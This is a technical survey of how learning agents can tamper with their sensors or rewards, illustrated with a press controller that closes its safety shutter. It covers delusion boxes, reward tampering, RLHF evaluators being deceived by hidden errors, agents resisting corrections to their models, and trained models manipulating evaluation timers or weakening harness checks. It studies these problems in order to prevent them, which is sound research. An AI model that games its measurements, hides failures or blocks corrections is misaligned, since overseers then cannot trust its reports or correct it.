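In 2011, Dewey argued that reinforcement learners would change their surroundings to get rewards without doing what their designers wanted, as Hibbard reports in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). In what Dewey calls *observation-utility maximisation*, an agent applies a utility function to its own history, so it has no reward signal to intercept. That history includes the agent's actions, so the function can be written to give no credit for a "clear" reading that comes after the agent closes the shutter.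 But this works only if the function uses the actions as well as the observations. The goal-seeking agent's function depends only on observations, and that agent uses the delusion box.

### Valuing what the model describes

Hibbard's own proposal computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model q of its environment from its history h. It then applies the utility function to the hidden states of that model:

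u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over the possible sequences z of hidden states

This is an expected utility over states, like the expected reward that an agent in a POMDP computes from its belief. But here the agent has to learn the model, so the designer must describe the relevant part of the world before knowing how the model will represent it.

In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each true or false. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, except that it has a 1% chance of taking the opposite value. The agent either sees s and v or replaces what it sees with values it chooses. It scores 1 when its guess matches r, which it never sees.

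An agent that keeps watching always knows the next r, because r copies an s that it has just seen. If it replaces a single observation, it has to predict s, and its next guess is right with probability 99%. As it replaces more observations, more random changes in s accumulate unseen. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone, because replacing them only makes its guesses worse.

Hibbard acknowledges several limits. The argument covers particular examples, not a broad class of agents. In an environment with no randomness, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it loses its reason to protect its sensors. The designer's description might also match nothing in the learned model, or the wrong thing. A short 2013 note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that the agent needs an accurate model, and that an agent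 with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than by deluding itself. The press controller whose sensor model omits the shutter is an example, since it is fooled without having any incentive to delude itself.

The utility function must also refer to the right part of the state. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues against Hibbard that some utility functions over states directly endorse self-delusion. The setting of a delusion box is part of the state of the world, so a function that values "the agent receives a reward of 1" is a function of the state, and an agent can maximise it by setting the box. Similarly, the press requirement "the log contains no stroke after an 'occupied' reading" is a condition on the state of the log, and closing the shutter fully satisfies it.

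### Drawing the incentives

*Causal influence diagrams* show where a motive to tamper with sensors can arise. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines them as graphs whose nodes are the agent's decisions, the utilities it maximises, and everything else that may vary. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

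The criterion applies to diagrams with one decision. The first step is to remove every arrow into the decision from an observation that could not improve the decision. The agent may have an incentive to influence a node X exactly when a path of arrows in the remaining diagram leads from X to a utility. Here "may" means that, for some choice of probabilities in the diagram, control over X would raise the agent's best expected utility.

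Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend how many calories a person should eat. Increasing the person's physical activity would improve fitness directly. Improving the tracker's firmware would improve fitness only by making the step count more accurate, which would lead to a better recommendation. They call the first an incentive for control and the second an incentive for information. Because the program already has the step count, it has neither kind of incentive for an estimate of walking distance that someone else computes from it.

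An agent can act on such an incentive only if its decisions can affect X. *Agent Incentives* (2021) therefore uses a narrower criterion, which requires a path from the decision through X to a utility. The press has the following relevant paths from the shutter.

| Objective | Path from the shutter to the utility |
|---|---|
| observations | shutter → reading → points |
| states | shutter → reading → decision to start → parts and injuries |
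| strokes, subject to a belief threshold | shutter → reading → belief → permission to start → strokes |

In the second row, the reading affects the utility only through the controller's own later decision. The controller can gain from influencing the reading only by making it more informative, so it has a reason to clean the lens and none to cover it. In the third row, a threshold outside the controller's control determines whether it may start. The diagram therefore can't rule out tampering, and the partly closed shutter shows that the controller does have a reason to tamper.

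A causal diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. The proof can also fail if the diagram is missing an arrow. For example, a designer who doesn't know that the controller can move the shutter will draw no path through the shutter, and may wrongly conclude that the controller has no incentive to move it.

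### Fake diamonds and four claims

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply these diagrams to agents that tamper with their rewards. They separate tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting the program that awards points, from tampering with its inputs. Closing the shutter is the second kind. They write the observation at time t as

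Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ describes how the observation currently depends on it. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes Θₜ outside the intended range.

In the running example, an agent moves around a grid and should push a diamond, not rocks, into a goal area. It sees only four squares near it, and it earns a reward for each diamond in its latest view of the goal area. Elsewhere in the grid, each visit to one square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

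The paper's four claims about input tampering describe how the motive changes with the agent's design.

| Claim | Agent | Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ordinary reinforcement learner | may have a reason to tamper with its inputs | none beyond the model |
| 7 | rewarded on its whole history | some reward function avoids the problem | a deterministic policy exists that reliably does the task |
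| 8 | rewarded on its beliefs, and plans for changes in its predictive model | may have a reason to preserve that model | the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private |
| 9 | rewarded on its beliefs, and ignores such changes when planning | has no reason to influence that model | the same |

Claim 7 holds because the history shows which actions the agent took. The designer can pick a deterministic policy that does the task and reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In the grid, this means rewarding the agent for going one step up, then one step right, then stopping. Everitt and colleagues admit that this is hardly practical, since anyone who knows such a policy could program it directly. A useful reward function has to reward success without specifying the actions that lead to it. For the press, it could count a "clear" reading only if the shutter was open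 when the controller took it. That works as long as only the controller moves the shutter. If an operator closes it by hand, the history looks the same as if it were open. The claim's assumption is also slightly too strong for the press, because no policy makes parts without ever risking a hand.

Belief-based rewards develop Hibbard's idea. A *predictive model* turns the history into a belief and uses it to predict future observations, and the reward depends on that belief. An agent that has just taped fake diamonds to its lens then gets no reward for them, because it does not believe they are real.

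This moves the problem to the predictive model, because the reward function depends on how that model encodes beliefs. In the paper's example, one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the second model replaces the first and the reward function stays the same, the agent begins to pursue the opposite outcome. An agent that anticipates this has a reason to prevent the replacement.

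The same motive can make an agent resist a correction. Suppose the press controller has a 0.1% belief threshold, and the designer discovers that the sensor never detects gloved hands. Under the corrected sensor model, the probability of a hand stays above 0.5% after any number of "clear" readings, so the controller could never start the press again. Under the old model, the update would lose 865 strokes per 1,000 cycles and prevent almost no injuries. A controller that plans ahead with the old model would therefore block the update if it could. Claim 9 avoids this by having the agent plan as if it would always use its current model. Such an agent has no motive to block the update, but it also has no motive to protect the model from accidental damage.

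"Private" in Claims 8 and 9 means that the predictive model and the beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption would fail for the press if an inspector read the controller's logged beliefs and stopped the machine when they looked wrong. The beliefs would then also affect output through the log, and the controller could gain by having beliefs that satisfy the inspector. Letting people inspect an agent's beliefs is still sensible, but the theorem does not cover an agent whose beliefs have such consequences.

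Even under both assumptions, Claim 9 solves the problem of tampered inputs only if the reward function can determine from the agent's belief whether the agent has done the task. This is easy when the belief is one number, as in the press example, and hard when it is the internal state of a large neural network. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the agent has succeeded, since a belief contains no more information than the history it is based on.

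Everitt and colleagues note that the motive to tamper is weaker when the agent and the reward function share a sensor, because tampering then deprives the agent of information it needs. If the press's camera also guides the metal sheet into position, a controller that covers it will spoil parts. If a separate camera guides the sheet, the controller can cover the hand detector without spoiling any. But engineers have good reasons to keep a safety sensor separate from production equipment. Sharing also helps only if the agent can't alter the safety signal alone. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner receives its reward and its other information through one channel, but it replaces only the reward.

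### Cleaning the lens and covering it

The definition of tampering relies on an "intended range", which somebody has to specify. Suppose a smear of oil raises the sensor's miss rate from 5% to 30%. Cleaning the lens changes how the readings depend on the state just as much as closing the shutter partway would. The only difference is that cleaning brings the relationship back into the intended range. A controller that may start after any "clear" reading has a reason to leave the oil there, because after cleaning it would make 25 fewer strokes per 1,000 cycles, all of which would have landed on hands. It is unclear whether leaving the oil counts as tampering, since the controller has changed nothing.

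The range also depends on circumstances. The designer intended the shutter to be closed during maintenance but open just before a stroke. The range must also concern the relevant facts, not only the sensor. Everitt and colleagues point out that a picture placed in front of a camera doesn't alter how the camera works, since the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The picture changes how the image depends on the diamonds or, in the press, on the hand.

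Another possible test, which doesn't require an intended range, is whether the change destroys information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard definition from statistics. One signal is no more informative than another if someone who sees only the second could produce the first from it, perhaps by adding random noise. Anyone with the real readings can produce a covered sensor's output by writing "clear" every time, but nobody can recover the real readings from that output. By this test, covering the lens destroys information and cleaning it restores some.

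The test is inconclusive when a change makes the sensor better in one way and worse in another. Suppose the original setting misses 5% of hands and gives false alarms in 2% of empty cycles, and a new setting misses 1% but gives false alarms in 10%. The new setting is neither more nor less informative, because its "clear" readings are stronger evidence but its "occupied" readings are weaker. Most operators would welcome the change and most production managers would not, so judging it requires knowing what the designer wanted.

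The intended range is therefore a separate requirement, and usually an unstated one. For the press, it might be that whenever a stroke is possible, the sensor must miss at most 5% of hands and give false alarms in at most 2% of empty cycles. This is a state requirement on the sensor, and the controller can only estimate whether it holds, so the designer again has to choose between certainty, a threshold and a bound. Writing the range down is still useful, because an inspector can then test the sensor with an artificial hand without working out why the controller acted as it did.

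*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes what an agent intends, which depends on why it chose its policy, from an incentive for control, which depends only on whether the best policies would benefit from controlling something. A controller might close the shutter to protect the lens from hot oil and then start the press. The operators would be in the same danger as if it had closed the shutter to get extra strokes, so a safety requirement should treat both as violations. The reason still matters for the repair, because an oil guard would end only the first behaviour. The second would continue until the designer changed the objective or took away the controller's access to the shutter.

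Everitt and colleagues don't expect barriers of that last kind to hold indefinitely against more capable agents, so they prefer to remove the agent's motive to tamper. But a mechanical lock is adequate for a press controller that has one shutter and no way to discover another route.

### When people are the sensor

Many AI systems learn from people's judgements instead of a detector. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of a system's attempts at a task, and the training process infers from their choices what to reward. These evaluators often see only part of what the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens if the training process assumes the evaluators see everything.

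Suppose a manager rates the press's shifts from a log that shows readings and strokes but not the shutter's position. The manager values a hand at 100 parts and trusts the original sensor model. Over 1,000 cycles, an honest controller makes 887 strokes, and the manager correctly values its shift at 387 parts on average. With the shutter closed throughout, the log shows 1,000 strokes after "clear" readings. The manager expects 5.64 of those strokes to hit a hand and values the shift at 436 parts, although its true value is −9,000 parts. Training on the manager's choices therefore rewards the controller for closing the shutter.

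Lang and colleagues define two ways training can go wrong by comparing a policy with one that is truly optimal. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs the average value evaluators would give it. E⁺ is the average amount by which evaluators overestimate a run, counting zero when they don't, and E⁻ is the same for underestimates. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than the optimal policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its E⁻ and J are both lower than the optimal policy's, which means it sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated.

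Their main theorem shows that at least one of these must occur if no policy both looks best and is truly best. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, which holds for the press if the state includes the reading.

1. The evaluators' error is the overestimate minus the underestimate, so J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻ for every policy.
2. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs than the truly best one, and a lower J.
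3. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger.
4. So its E⁺ is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is smaller, which is overjustification.

In one example, a software assistant can hide the error messages from an installation. The evaluator sees a log with no errors and can't tell whether the assistant skipped the step or hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log. If the evaluator is too suspicious when the log shows nothing, the assistant learns to produce long reports that nobody wants.

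This depends on the evaluators not knowing the policy. If they knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, their average estimate would be correct. Even a manager who knew only that hands are inside in 10% of cycles should be suspicious of a shift with no "occupied" readings, because a shift without tampering would have about 113.

Giving the training process information about what the evaluators can see helps, but is not always enough. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators on two versions of each of two examples. Training found the best policy in three of the four cases, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF found it in none. In the remaining case, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so the feedback gives only an average value for the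 two, and more of it cannot separate them.

An assistant whose objective exactly matches the person's may still have reasons to limit what that person sees. Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation-interfering* if another available action would have the same effect on the world and give the person strictly more information. They find three reasons to take such actions.

- The assistant knows something it cannot say. A person wants to install one of several versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the rest of the system. If its only means of communication is to remove items from the list of available versions, it should remove the incompatible ones.
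- The assistant wants to learn the person's preferences. By misrepresenting which options are available, it can make a routine choice reveal a preference that will matter later.
- The person makes mistakes. Suppose one of two options is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7. A short summary says which is better, and a long manual also says by how much. A common model of human error makes mistakes likelier when the options seem close in value. With the parameter Emmons and colleagues use, the person gets 3.93 on average from the summary and 3.86 from the manual.

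The first reason disappears if the assistant can talk freely to the person, and both disappear if they can talk freely to each other. Both results assume that communication takes no time or effort and that the two understand each other.

The first case also shows that one can't always judge interference one action at a time. Someone who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because a missing item means "incompatible". Emmons and colleagues prove that when both sides act optimally, the assistant never needs a policy that interferes when judged as a whole. They also show that even when the assistant does interfere, a person who knows the policy can keep accurate, though less certain, beliefs. The press controller that models the shutter is in this position, since its belief of 10% is correct but unhelpful.

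### Tampering by trained models

Trained language models have already altered the measurements that evaluate them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes research-engineering tests by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in which some models manipulated the timer that measured how fast their programs ran. In the terms used for the press, the true running time is the state, the timer's output is the observation, and the objective rewards a low reading. Other cases in the survey, such as using cached answers or fitting a program to the visible tests, are forms of *reward hacking* (raising a score without doing the intended task) that need not alter the measurement.

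The survey also compares two related models on a benchmark of reward hacking with software tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a flaw in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This increase would be expected if training on an imperfect score teaches models to exploit it, but it is a single comparison within one family of models. The figures measure exploits, not sensor tampering specifically. Both models date from around the start of 2025, and current models may have very different rates. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that such studies report whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed, which would help distinguish a habit tied to one flaw from a general tendency to look for flaws.

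Tampering can do more damage when an agent improves its own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) concerns agents that rewrite their harness, the code around a model that runs its tasks and checks the results. Later versions inherit these changes, so one weakened check can distort every later round of improvement. The paper therefore audits the sequence of harness changes, whereas earlier benchmarks test whether an agent cheats on a particular task.

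Researchers have mostly looked for reward hacking by reading records of what agents did. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) instead builds opportunities to cheat into a set of text-based games so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. In the press example, the equivalent would be a switch that records each time the shutter closes. The switch would count that kind of tampering exactly, but it would miss a controller that blinded the sensor another way.

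## Requirements about states that no observation can settle

A switch can count shutter closings because each closing has an observable effect, but some differences between states affect nothing the agent could observe, whatever it does. Suppose the press controller gets information only from its sensor, so it never learns how a stroke turned out, and that two worlds are possible. In the hand world, an operator's hand is inside in 10% of cycles, as before. In the rag world, the operators use tongs and no hand is ever inside, but in 10% of cycles somebody has left a rag between the dies. The sensor reads "occupied" for a rag with probability 0.95, the same as for a hand.

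Each history has the same probability in both worlds, whatever policy the controller follows. Such worlds are *observationally equivalent*. A policy picks each action from the history, so the controller behaves the same way in both. If it starts after one "clear" reading, it makes 887 strokes per 1,000 cycles in either world. Five of those strokes land on hands in the hand world and none do in the rag world, where the controller could start in all 1,000 cycles without hurting anyone.

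More data doesn't help. By Bayes' rule, the controller's odds after a history h are

Pr(hand world | h) / Pr(rag world | h) = [Pr(hand world) / Pr(rag world)] × [Pr(h | hand world) / Pr(h | rag world)]

and the last factor is always 1. After a million readings, the controller still has its *prior* odds, the ones it had before any reading. A belief requirement then depends on a number that no evidence can correct. If the controller gives the hand world a prior probability of 1%, its belief in a hand never exceeds 1%, so under a 1% threshold it may start even after a series of "occupied" readings. If it starts in every cycle and the hand world is the real one, it crushes 100 hands per 1,000 cycles without its belief in that world ever changing.

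Whether two worlds are equivalent for an agent depends on what it can observe and do. An operator can tell a hand from a rag at a glance, and a controller that received accident reports would soon learn which world it was in, though only after an injury. When an agent can check a fact only at some loss, it can weigh that loss against the risk. But a controller with only this sensor could never tell the hand world from the rag world unless somebody else gave it another source of information. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, make a similar distinction between *active reinforcement learning*, where an agent can always see its reward by accepting a penalty, and problems where the agent can never observe some rewards.

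### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, asks what an agent can learn when it doesn't see its reward directly. For example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, might pay for malaria prevention in Africa. She may never see the result, but someone could measure it. Another person might care about the welfare of an invisible monster that has no effect on anything observable. Kosoy wants a theory that covers the first kind of reward but not the second.

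A simple unlearnable case has two actions and only one possible observation. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to a good state worth 1 and the second to a bad state worth 0. Under the other hypothesis, the reverse is true. If the hypotheses are equally likely, every policy earns ½ per step on average, while an agent that knew the right hypothesis would earn 1. This shortfall, called *regret*, never shrinks, even though the agent can't make any irreversible mistake.

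One could replace the hidden reward with the agent's expectation of it, as in belief-based rewards. Kosoy shows that this preserves every policy's expected total reward but not its regret. In the example, the expected reward is always ½, so an agent that knew how the world worked would also score ½, and the regret drops to zero. The agent still spends half its time in the bad state on average, even though its zero regret makes it look perfect.

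Kosoy solves this by defining rewards over *instrumental states*. A one-step instrumental state gives the probability of each observation for every action. An instrumental state for n + 1 steps also gives the n-step state that follows each action and observation. Extending this to infinitely many steps gives a complete prediction of what the agent would observe under every policy. Situations with the same predictions count as one instrumental state, so the good and bad states above are the same instrumental state, as are a hand in the hand world and a rag in the rag world.

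Kosoy gives two definitions of an *instrumental reward function*.

- It is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. *Affine* means that a lottery between states is worth the average of their values. *Continuous* means that, to any chosen precision, the reward depends on only finitely many future steps.
- It is the expected score of an experiment. The experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, whatever the environment, and the score is a bounded function of the resulting record.

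Suppose a finished part can be given a load test or a heat test, but not both, because either test destroys it. In one batch, half the parts would pass both tests and half would fail both. In another, half would pass only the load test and half would pass only the heat test. No test can distinguish the batches, because a part from either batch has an even chance of passing whichever test it gets. A reward of 1 for parts on which the tests would agree, and 0 for the rest, would average 1 in the first batch and 0 in the second, so it is not an instrumental reward function. A reward equal to the share of the two tests that a part would pass is an instrumental reward function. Choosing a test by coin toss and scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure gives an estimate of that share.

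Kosoy proves that the two definitions are equivalent. An experiment's expected score is affine because mixing environments mixes the records in the same proportions. It is continuous because the experiment has almost certainly stopped by some fixed time. For the converse, Kosoy constructs an experiment that chooses actions at random, favouring those whose results can change the reward most, as the coin does in the example.

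The experiment estimates the reward for the state that existed when the experiment began, and it may ruin that state. Kosoy imagines a paperclip-making machine that uses levers to control manipulators in a closed box. Opening a shutter lets the machine see the metal inside, but also makes the manipulators move chaotically and spoil the metal's shape. The machine should therefore open the shutter only occasionally, to learn what the levers do.

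If a press controller has only its existing sensor, no instrumental reward function can penalise strokes on hands in the hand world without equally penalising strokes on rags in the rag world. The designer can conclude from this that the controller needs another sensor to meet the requirement.

Kosoy also gives a bound on regret, assuming that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent sees which state it is in but not what that state is worth. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see the metal but has to find out which metal is heavier. Experiments must also end within a limited average time, and there must be no *traps*, meaning mistakes that permanently reduce what the agent can achieve. The bound applies to regret averaged over the agent's prior, not to each environment separately. It shrinks per step roughly as the cube root of 1 − γ,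 where γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one's. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound on regret per step is about a tenth as large for an agent that looks 1,000 times as far ahead.

A requirement that forbids even one violation fits badly with this, because nothing the agent does later can make up for the first. The agent's destruction causes another difficulty. If the agent receives no information afterwards, all possible futures from then on share one instrumental state and one reward. A bodyguard robot that stops a bullet with its body could not prefer a future in which the person escapes to one in which the person dies anyway. Designers care about such differences, since a press can still injure people after its controller has failed. Kosoy suggests having an adviser steer the agent past traps, which might also allow different rewards after the agent's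 destruction, but leaves the proof to future work.

### Rewards that a monitor hides

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that sees the state but not always the reward. The environment produces a reward after every action, and a monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward or the symbol ⊥ in its place. The monitor has its own states and actions, such as whether the owner is at home and whether the agent asks for feedback. The agent's task is still to maximise all the rewards, seen or not, so a household robot that spills water while its owner is out has done something bad even if the floor dries before the owner returns.

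The way an agent treats ⊥ strongly affects what it learns. Parisi and colleagues tried several methods on a 3 × 3 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 10 for entering certain cells, and a penalty of 0.2 for asking for feedback. An agent that counted ⊥ as zero walked through the penalty cells without asking for feedback, then asked for it on reaching the goal. An agent that ignored every step without feedback learned to ask for it everywhere. The method that works is to learn a model of the rewards from the steps with feedback and use its predictions for the other steps. This converges to the best policy if the agent can keep returning to every state, can sometimes see the reward for each action in each state, and is never shown a false reward by the monitor.

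An agent may never observe some rewards. Parisi and colleagues call two processes indistinguishable if, under every policy, each possible record of what the agent sees is equally likely in both. This is the same as observational equivalence. A process is *solvable* if some single policy is best in all the processes that the agent cannot distinguish from it, and *unsolvable* otherwise. An extreme case is a *hopeless* process, in which the agent can learn nothing about the environment's rewards, for example because the monitor hides them all. Under Parisi and colleagues' definition, a hidden reward makes a process unsolvable only if it could change which policy is best. Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a process is unsolvable if even one reward never appears.

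For unsolvable processes, Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing the policy whose worst case is best:

maximise over policies π: the lowest expected total reward of π in any indistinguishable process

In an example from Kazemipour and colleagues, an agent can move up, right or left. Gold is up, a snake is to the right, and on the left is either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent will never see what is on the left, so a policy that plans for the worst case goes up, even if the treasure is on the left.

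Such a policy is harder to learn than to state. An agent that is optimistic about unseen rewards will search forever for those that never appear, while an agent that assumes the worst may give up on rewards that are only hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues propose an algorithm that assumes the worst about unseen rewards but regularly switches to a second routine designed only to make rewards visible. They prove that the experience it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even when some rewards never appear.

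The worst-case rule makes the press controller treat every rag as a hand. If the rag world is real, the controller gives up 113 harmless strokes per 1,000 cycles, which seems reasonable to accept for protection in the hand world. The rule is less helpful when each action might be the bad one. In Kosoy's example with two actions, the best policy under the rule is to toss a coin at every step, which earns ½ on average under either hypothesis.

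### Generalising from visible rewards

Under indistinguishability, a hidden reward could be anything, but a neural network trained on visible rewards also predicts hidden ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested such predictions with a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room. The reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, -1 for watering a wet one and -0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In one experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, since watering on the right might be harmful, but the robot did about equally well in both halves. The network applied what it had learned on the left to the right because the plants look the same on both sides. Its predictions were correct because the experimenters had also made the rewards the same, which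 the robot could not check.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling define *overgeneralisation* as the network's mean squared error on hidden rewards divided by its error on visible ones. In the half-monitored room the ratio was 1.004. They then added cacti to the right half only, where watering one gives a reward of -1. The ratio rose to over two billion, and the robot watered cacti about as often as plants, although its observations distinguish the two. The ratio was so large mainly because the error on visible rewards was almost zero. If the predictions stay within the range of the rewards, the squared error on hidden ones can't exceed 4. A robot with a far smaller ratio could therefore water just as many cacti.

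The proposed remedy trains 500 networks on the same visible rewards, each from a different random starting point. Their predictions should be similar for familiar plants and often differ for new ones. The *k-of-N* method then repeatedly draws N networks at random and improves the policy according to the average of the k lowest ratings it receives from them. In the test, both halves had ordinary plants and cacti, but the unmonitored half also had kinds of plant that the robot had never seen in training. The robot sees each kind as three numbers, which are 1, 1, 0 for an ordinary plant and 0, 1, 1 for a cactus.

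| Kind of plant | Waterings per episode, ordinary policy | 5-of-10 policy | 1-of-10 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| new: 1, 0, 0 | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| new: 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| new: 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |

The ordinary policy watered the 1, 0, 0 plants about as often as ordinary ones, perhaps because their numbers are the exact opposite of a cactus's. The cautious policies watered the 1, 0, 0 plants about 80% less and ordinary plants more. That is a good result, although the figure of 4.01 is very uncertain (95% interval 0.81 to 8.02). Going from 5-of-10 to 1-of-10 made little difference.

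This kind of caution depends on differences between the networks' predictions. If a press's networks were trained to recognise hands from trials with a bare artificial hand, all 500 might classify a gloved hand as empty space, and even the most cautious policy would start the stroke. An 80% reduction also falls far short of a requirement that something never happen.

### Goals about the environment

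The same difficulty arises when designers train an agent to pursue a goal. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call it the problem of "generalizable environmental goals" in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, meaning goals about the environment that an agent keeps pursuing even when it could fool its sensors instead. *Environmental goals*, an article from Arbital, an online collection on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that should put an apricot on a plate. A person watches the plate and presses a reward button when they see an apricot there.

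1. The designer wants a certain state of the environment, namely an apricot on the plate.
2. Training can respond only to signals from the environment, such as camera images and button presses.
3. During training the signal and the goal coincide, because the agent has no other way to produce the signal.
4. The training data therefore fit the goal "get the signal" as well as they fit "put an apricot on the plate".
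5. A more capable agent has other ways to get the signal, such as making a fake apricot or taking control of the button, and some of them may be easier.
6. Training that works well at first may therefore produce an agent that later pursues the signal without the apricot.

Arbital poses a toy version of this problem with hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ, where E₁ is the goal. At first, limits on the agent's actions keep some of the other variables at zero, and the reward then equals E₁. Once the designer lifts the limits, the agent can get the reward more easily through those variables. A successful agent would instead use its new abilities to achieve E₁ more often. The problem also requires that the agent can eventually interfere with every sensor, since otherwise it might succeed merely by pursuing a sensor reading that always matches E₁.

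The last step of the argument is correct only with the word "may". The researcher Alex Turner once argued that no reward based only on what an agent currently sees could specify good behaviour, because very different states can produce the same image. For example, a picture of people dying might be real or faked. Turner no longer endorses this argument, because it treats the reward function as specifying the agent's goal. Turner now thinks that rewards only shape the computations inside an agent during training, and that the trained agent need not pursue reward at all. An agent trained with the button may therefore end up pursuing the signal, the apricot or something else. The fourth step still holds, since the designer can't tell from the training data which goal the agent has learned.

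Taylor and colleagues suggest specifying a goal by similarity to an example. Suppose the agent should put a sandwich in a room, and G is a state in which there certainly is one. The agent learns a function φ that summarises each state in a few numbers, and then it values a state S by how close its summary is to that of G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

This depends on φ separating real sandwiches from fake ones. They compare three states.

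- In A, there is a sandwich in the room.
- In B, there is a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and the agent has tricked a person into pressing the button.
- In C, the agent has replaced its sensors' input with a delusion box that simulates A.

If the agent chooses φ to help predict future observations, φ should separate A from B, because moving the camera would reveal the photograph, even if doing so takes effort. φ need not separate A from C, because the agent can no longer do anything that would lead to different observations in the two. In Kosoy's terms, A and C are one instrumental state.

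Taylor and colleagues therefore propose using the state just before C, when the agent could still have looked and found no sandwich. φ should put that earlier state far from A, and if φ may change only slowly from one moment to the next, then C must also be far from A. They say this idea still needs formal study. But the limit still allows gradual changes, so an agent that replaced its sensors' input little by little might bring φ(C) close to φ(A).

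### Finding the hand inside a learned model

An agent that has learned a model of its environment may already represent the fact that its designer cares about, but the designer still has to find that representation in the model. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, describes the task as teaching a machine that certain pictures have strawberries among their causes, rather than that the pictures themselves matter.

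In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski compares ways to specify requirements about states of the world. Suppose a system is meant to learn to build bridges from labelled examples. If its classifier works on observations, a video of a bridge will satisfy it. Designers can add such videos as negative examples, but they can't foresee every trick the system might discover as it keeps learning. A better approach is to have the system learn a model of the world without regard to any goal, and then train the classifier on the states of that model. The system can then reject even a new trick because the model contains no bridge.

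Demski points out a serious flaw in this approach. The examples fit the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "whatever the people labelled as building a bridge in these examples" at least as well as they fit the intended meaning, and better if the people made mistakes. Negative examples can't rule this hypothesis out, because they have labels too. Suppose a technician records whether a hand is inside the press during the sensor trials. The controller might learn to avoid starting when a technician has recorded a hand. In normal production there is no technician, so it would always start.

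Demski's tentative remedy is to ask people about imaginary cases, such as a bridge in a world where nobody labels anything. This requires the system to describe the states of its model in terms people can understand, which is itself a hard problem. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, by the research organisation ARC, describes a different approach, which is to look for the reason parts of a model's output are correlated. In the press example, this means looking for whatever makes two readings in the same cycle tend to agree. In the hand world that is a hand, but a rag would produce exactly the same correlation, so a model learned from the readings alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

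Once the designer has found the right variable, they must keep track of it as the model changes. Demski suggests retraining the classifier on the original examples after each change. This preserves its answers on those examples but not necessarily elsewhere. Suppose the old model has a single state for "hand inside", and an improved one distinguishes bare hands from gloved ones. If all the original trials used a bare hand, a new classifier that recognises only bare hands would still get every example right. Kosoy avoids this problem by using an instrumental reward function. The states of any model correspond to instrumental states, so the function applies to all of them. However, the designer must then express the goal through observable consequences, and Kosoy leaves open how best to extend a goal defined in only one model.

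### Preferences without a function of states

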